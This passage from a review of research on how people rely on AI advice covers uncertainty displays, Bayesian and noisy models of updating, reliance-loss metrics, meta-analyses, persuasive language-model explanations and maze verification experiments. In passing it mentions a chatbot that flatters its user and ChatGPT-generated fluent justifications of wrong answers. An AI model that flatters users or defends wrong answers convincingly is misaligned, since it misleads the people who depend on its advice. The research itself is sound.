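Finer detail about uncertainty does not reliably help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. When the display marked uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), users agreed with the AI more often but were no better at detecting its errors. When it marked uncertainty for each stated relation, users clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, so the markings partly replaced the checking they were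 meant to prompt. These users also reported relying more on the AI, including on its stated uncertainty.

### Are these errors noise?

AI assistance sometimes made radiologists worse. This does not by itself refute the Boltzmann model, since a Boltzmann chooser can also do worse with extra information, as in the example of the manual and the summary. But the radiologists' stated probabilities themselves got worse, in a direction that the researchers could predict from what the AI and the radiologist had each seen.

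*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 377 people each saw 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then said "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", without giving a number, and participants could revise their estimates. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it, so most of them would have done better by always following the AI.

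The table compares participants' average revisions with those given by Bayes' rule, calculated from the AI's true error rates and assuming its errors are unrelated to the participants'. The last column gives the predictions of weighted inertial updating. Under this rule, a person keeps her estimate if she already leans the same way as the AI, and otherwise moves it 56% of the way towards even odds.

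| Estimate before | AI's recommendation | Average estimate after | Bayes' rule | Inertial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% | 29% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% | 48% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% | 52% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% | 71% |

Undecided participants changed their beliefs least and nearly certain participants changed theirs most, the opposite of what Bayes' rule predicts. Kovach and colleagues also fitted a distorted version of Bayes' rule, of the kind that described the radiologists, but it predicted new data worse than both the inertial rule and another non-Bayesian rule.

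Some of the large revisions may have been sensible. A participant who says 2.5% but knows she is often wrong when she feels sure has good reason to reconsider if the AI disagrees. The researchers tried versions of the Bayesian model in which the AI's advice depends on what the person has seen, and the ranking did not change. Half of the participants saw the AI's error rates with every recommendation, and they revised their estimates in much the same way as the rest.

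The payment rule penalised the squared difference between a participant's estimate and the truth. If a participant is a Boltzmann chooser whose real belief is p, the probability that she reports r is proportional to exp(−β(r − p)²), on a suitable scale for β. This is a bell curve centred on p and cut off at 0 and 1, so her reports should vary around her belief and seldom repeat exactly. But 78.6% of the participants' estimates stayed exactly the same after the advice. Some of this may be inertia, since leaving a slider where it is takes no effort, but the Boltzmann formula doesn't account for inertia.

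Noise cannot explain the large jumps either. If noise caused them, the cut-off at 0 would push reported estimates near 0 upwards on average, whatever the AI said. Yet when the AI agreed with participants who were already at least 90% sure, they changed their estimates by less than one point on average.

Raising the stakes is another way to test whether the errors were carelessness, because in the Boltzmann model it has the same effect as raising β. Agarwal and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group of radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the effects of AI assistance were not significantly different for that group. This result does not support the carelessness explanation, though the test is weak because the radiologists may already have been trying their best.

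Agarwal and colleagues model a radiologist's decision whether to recommend treatment as depending on her stated probability plus a random term, which they attribute to unobserved preferences, much as McFadden did. A realistic model of these radiologists therefore needs both a biased belief and a variable choice based on it. The bound log(n)/β applies only to the choice, and a higher β would make the radiologist in the X-ray example act more consistently on her mistaken 59%.

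## Do explanations help people tell right AI advice from wrong?

A doctor can use an AI's stated confidence to judge how far to trust its recommendation. Developers add explanations hoping she will also see for herself when the recommendation is wrong. An explanation computed from inputs she already has can't improve a perfectly rational doctor's decisions, so it can help only because real doctors reason imperfectly. In many experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. The clearest exceptions are tasks in which checking an explained answer takes much less effort than finding one.

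### More agreement without better judgement

A person relies on an AI appropriately when she accepts its right advice and rejects its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance.

Suppose diagnostic software gives the right yes-or-no recommendation for 70 of 100 patients, and a doctor cannot tell which 70. At first she accepts half of its recommendations. The developer then adds a fluent explanation to each one, and the doctor accepts 90%. The table gives the number of patients with and without the explanations.

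| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (70 patients) | 35, then 63 (appropriate) | 35, then 7 (underreliance) |
| AI wrong (30 patients) | 15, then 27 (overreliance) | 15, then 3 (appropriate) |

Her decisions go from 50% right to 66% right. She has not become any better at spotting errors, since she now accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove that this happens whenever an AI is right more than half the time. If it is right with probability p, and a person who cannot spot its errors accepts a share A of its advice, her expected accuracy on yes-or-no decisions is

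(1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

With p = 0.7, each 10-percentage-point increase in acceptance raises accuracy by 4 points. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had worked.

The formula also gives a benchmark for real data. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right about 67.4% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations accepted 85.9% of its advice and were right 61.5% of the time. Accepting the same share at random would have made them right 62.5% of the time. Participants who saw interactive explanations accepted more of the advice (87.9%) but were right less often (60.7%).

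In a small sample, luck can look like skill. If an AI gets seven of ten cases right and a person accepts seven of its recommendations at random, she has an 18% chance of getting more cases right than the AI.

Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given rate of acceptance to 1 for the best. This score can also mislead, because the doctor's score drops from 0.5 to 0.3 when she starts accepting 90% of the advice, even though her ability to spot errors hasn't changed. It is safer to compare the share of right advice that a person accepts with the share of wrong advice that they accept.

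Someone who cannot spot the AI's errors does best by accepting every recommendation, which in this example makes her right 70% of the time. By the usual definition, she overrelies on the AI in all 30 cases where it is wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it as a strategy. Accepting a wrong recommendation is a mistake when judged by its outcome, but it can still be a good strategy if the AI was more likely to be right than she was.

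Counting acceptances can also exaggerate the AI's influence. On a yes-or-no question, someone who ignores the AI and guesses will agree with about half of its errors. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measures that compare a person's decisions before and after the advice. One is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who have already given an answer may cling to it.

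### The wrong amount or the wrong cases?

A person may follow an AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in how often she follows the AI from errors in which cases she follows it. It defines her reliance level as the share of their disagreements in which she takes the AI's side.

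Suppose a doctor and her software disagree about 100 patients, and exactly one of them is right about each. For 50 patients with blurred X-rays, the software is right 80% of the time. For the other 50, who have unusual medical histories, the doctor is right 80% of the time. She would be right about 50 patients if she always followed the software, or if she always followed her own judgment. A rational person who knew these figures would side with the software on the blurred X-rays and with the doctor on the rest, and would be right about 80 patients. Combining the two judgments can therefore add at most 30 right decisions to what either achieves alone.

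The doctor actually sides with the software for 35 of the blurred X-rays and 25 of the unusual histories, which makes her right about 56 patients. A rational person who had to side with the software 60 times would do so for all 50 blurred X-rays and only 10 of the other patients, and would be right about 74. This divides the doctor's total loss of 24 into two parts:

- Reliance loss, from siding with the software too often, is 80 − 74 = 6.
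- Discrimination loss, from siding with it in the wrong cases, is 74 − 56 = 18.

Guo and colleagues divide both by the 30 decisions at stake, which gives 20% and 60%. Telling this doctor to trust the software less would not help. If she sided with it 50 times instead of 60, in the same proportions as before, she would be right about 55 patients instead of 56.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to the law-school admission questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Explanations had raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that overreliance had cancelled the benefit. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants sided with the AI too often, but found that this accounted for very little of their loss, nearly all of which came from choosing the wrong cases in which to side with it.

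In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of their judgments would have improved little on the AI alone. Participants who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap, but the two groups had similar reliance losses.

A rational benchmark fitted to unique cases memorises the answers, as in the chest X-ray demonstration, so the method tends to overstate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped.

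### Pooling the experiments

Researchers have pooled hundreds of experiments on how people perform with AI. They measure an effect by dividing the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. These reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since one experiment can compare several groups or outcomes. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, specifically examined what explanations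 add, using 33 studies from 27 articles.

| Comparison | Source | Evidence | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 effect sizes | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Person with AI against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 1,955 effect sizes | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 effect sizes | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
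| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 171 effect sizes | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Explained AI advice against no help | Haag | 4,589 participants | +0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained AI advice against AI advice alone | Haag | 7,706 participants | +0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. In the 2024 data, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

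In one experiment, for example, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In the 2024 data, AI explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 data, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That comparison is exploratory, and the studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. People can also improve on their unaided performance by accepting more advice from a good AI, without getting better at spotting its errors. The automated method may add mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

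Haag's last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of explanations, because both groups received the AI's advice. An effect of 0.09 would be less than one percentage point of accuracy in the example above. In studies at low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not significant. It was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns about bias and 0.28 in those at high risk, for instance because the researchers had not made clear how they assigned people to groups. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, with an interval that just included zero. The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that highlighted influential features, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the prediction.

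Haag included only classification tasks and measured only accuracy, so even this small gain may come from people agreeing with the AI more often. An average can also be near zero because explanations help in one task and harm in another. Results comparing explained with unexplained advice varied moderately, mostly because of a few unusual comparisons.

### Can people learn what an explanation means?

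In a typical experiment on AI advice, participants make about 30 decisions in one session and never find out which were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026) that this makes people look worse at using AI than they are. A doctor who learns her patients' outcomes might notice that the AI tends to be wrong when its heatmap highlights the edge of an X-ray. Without those outcomes, she couldn't learn that the highlighting signals a likely error.

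A reanalysis of the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis found that participants were told the right answers in only 10 of them. When people received explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both, the combination performed better by 0.30. The difference between the two groups was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

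This result is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their average ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so the result may instead reflect easier tasks or better explanations in the studies that offered feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it. In the three studies for which they had data on each decision, people gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only if they had useful signals to learn from.

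### Explanations that persuade

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. They give reasons why the answer is right, but those reasons may have little to do with how the model produced it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these explanations affect people who do not know the answer.

The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. The researchers had generated its explanations in advance by asking ChatGPT to justify either the right answer or the wrong one. Some answers also came with three links to sources.

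The table shows the share of answers that participants agreed with, their resulting accuracy, and what their accuracy would have been if the AI had been right 90% of the time and they had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates.

| What participants saw | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Accuracy, AI 50% right | Accuracy, AI 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
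| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without explanations, participants agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. When the AI was wrong, explanations also made people more confident in their final answer and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. A follow-up question can expose an error, so people who are satisfied by an explanation may miss a chance to find it.

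Links to sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, though people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. If the whole 10-point fall came from the 28% who opened one, about a third of them must have changed their minds. For everyone else, the links may only have made the answer look more credible, as several participants said they did. The links also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when the AI's answer was wrong. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and invented or irrelevant ones may not help as much.

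When an AI is usually right, explanations that only persuade people can seem to help them judge its advice, as the last column of the table shows. People are less accurate with explanations alone than with sources alone if the AI is right half the time, but more accurate if it is right 90% of the time. Accuracy is the same with either when the AI is right about 75% of the time.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted the answers with these explanations less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. This suggests that some people read explanations and check them, but the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and three questions are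 too few to rule out other causes.

Explanations may also change whom people hold responsible for a decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars cost more or less than $15,000. About half the participants saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's advice. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback.

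On average, participants switched from a right answer to wrong advice 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times. If they started out right about 62% of the time, this imbalance would appear even if they changed right and wrong answers equally readily, so it doesn't show that wrong advice was more persuasive.

Participants who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with switching to wrong advice more often. Among participants with similar trust and similar views on responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent switched to wrong advice less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency both helps people catch errors and makes them less watchful.

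The explanations had little measurable effect on what people did. They correlated at 0.105 with switching to wrong advice and 0.039 with switching to right advice, and neither correlation is statistically significant with 200 people. Participants answered the questions about trust after finishing the task, so following the AI often may have led some to report more trust.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

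A person who accepts unchecked advice may be making a reasonable choice. Suppose a right answer is worth v to her, the AI is right with probability p, and a check that would reveal any error costs her effort worth k. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × v > k

An explanation helps her catch errors if it lowers k enough to reverse this inequality. If checking it is as hard as solving the original problem, she has no more reason to check than before. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that most earlier experiments used explanations of this kind. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as answering the question from the passage.

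Five experiments tested the idea with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Without explanations, people accepted more of the AI's errors in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer errors and were right more often. This fits the theory, because a small maze is nearly as easy to solve as to check.

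The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI listed the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted as many errors as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. However, an AI that could mark its own mistakes could also avoid making them. Even the ordinary highlighted path always exposed the error, which few real explanations do. A language model that is wrong about Brazil, for example, can still produce a consistent and convincing paragraph.

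Another of the experiments varied the bonus participants earned for each maze they solved correctly. They accepted fewer of the AI's errors when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was 1 cent. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking its suggestions perfectly adds a fifth of the bonus on average, which is 0.2 cents for the smaller bonus and 10 cents for the larger one. At the usual pay in these experiments, $4 for 20 minutes, participants earn 0.2 cents in 0.6 seconds and 10 cents in 30 seconds, so accepting a suggestion unchecked for a 1-cent bonus is hardly careless.

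Researchers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, people accepted less wrong advice under such measures, but also less right advice, and they did best with the versions they liked least.

The maze results support both Fok and Weld's emphasis on verification and their pessimism about other tasks, most of which do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. For example, no explanation can prove that a patient has an infection the way a highlighted path can prove that a maze has a solution. For factual questions, links to sources may be the nearest equivalent to a highlighted path, because reading a relevant page is often easier than finding it.

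### Bias or saved effort?

Psychologists have often attributed overreliance on AI to bias. They say people treat a fluent explanation as a sign of competence, or fixate on the AI's answer and stop thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, which leads to different predictions.

| Change | If people are saving effort | If explanations persuade by being there | What experiments found |
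|---|---|---|---|
| Higher reward for right answers | They accept fewer errors | Little change | Fewer errors accepted in mazes, but no significant change in the effect of AI on radiologists |
| Explanation harder to check | They accept more errors | Little change | More errors accepted in mazes |
| Explanation that does not help checking | No change | They accept more advice, right or wrong | No change for written maze paths, but more acceptance for random heatmaps and language models' explanations |

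The maze results favour the saved-effort account. The bonus effect alone does not rule out Boltzmann noise, which also predicts fewer mistakes at higher stakes. The comparison between highlighted and written paths is stronger evidence, because a Boltzmann chooser who already has correct beliefs about the maze gains nothing from either, while a person who needs effort to form correct beliefs gains more from the one that is easier to use.

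Random highlighting made people accept more advice about hotel reviews, and an explanation made them more confident in a false claim about Brazil. Saved effort does not explain either result. Both suggest that explanations work by persuading people, at least when people have no practical way to check the advice.

Being persuaded by an explanation can be rational. Outside the laboratory, an adviser who can give specific figures is probably right more often than one who cannot. Kim and colleagues removed that correlation by having ChatGPT defend wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and participants got no feedback that would have revealed this. Even someone who had updated correctly on her past experience would have been misled. Her mistake would be a wrong model of the adviser, like that of the user who doesn't know that her chatbot flatters her.

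Berger and colleagues cite a related argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that many of these experiments do not give even an ideal reasoner enough information to find the best response. In such experiments, a participant's error does not show bias. A better test would tell one group that the AI explains its wrong answers just as fluently as its right ones, and let another group learn this from feedback. If fluent explanations still raised acceptance of the AI's advice by as much as before in both groups, the reason could not be that participants didn't know this about the AI.

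Current evidence suggests both accounts are partly right. When people can check an answer, effort and reward affect whether they do. Otherwise, they judge it by how it looks, which may be a sensible habit that works badly with language models.

### From online workers to experts

Much of this evidence comes from crowdworkers, who answer questions online for a few dollars. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but in the 2026 data, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. That comparison is exploratory and measures overall performance, so we can't tell from it whether experts are better at spotting the AI's errors.

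Experts differ from online workers on several factors in the effort calculation. Kim and colleagues paid participants $3.75 regardless of their answers, so participants had little reason to open a link beyond curiosity or pride. A doctor has far more at stake in getting the answer right, but she also has less time to spare. She can check an explanation against what she already knows, while the maze task was chosen because it needs no special knowledge.

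The direction of the error may also differ, since the radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities gave them too little weight. Persuasive explanations might therefore improve some doctors' decisions just by making them agree more often with accurate software. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor who rejects more than a fifth of its advice will be less accurate than the AI, even if she rejects every wrong answer.

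Checking becomes less worthwhile as an AI improves. A careful check finds an error in one of every five cases if the AI is right 80% of the time, but in only one of every 50 if it is right 98% of the time. If the stakes and the effort of checking stay the same, a doctor may then sensibly stop checking. She would accept nearly all of the remaining errors, so her measured rate of overreliance would rise even as her decisions improved.

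Neither the maze experiments nor the meta-analyses can predict how often a particular group of doctors will catch an AI's mistakes. A hospital could find out by testing its own doctors on past cases with known outcomes, with and without the AI's explanations. It would need to include enough cases in which the AI was wrong, and to record separately how often the doctors accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.
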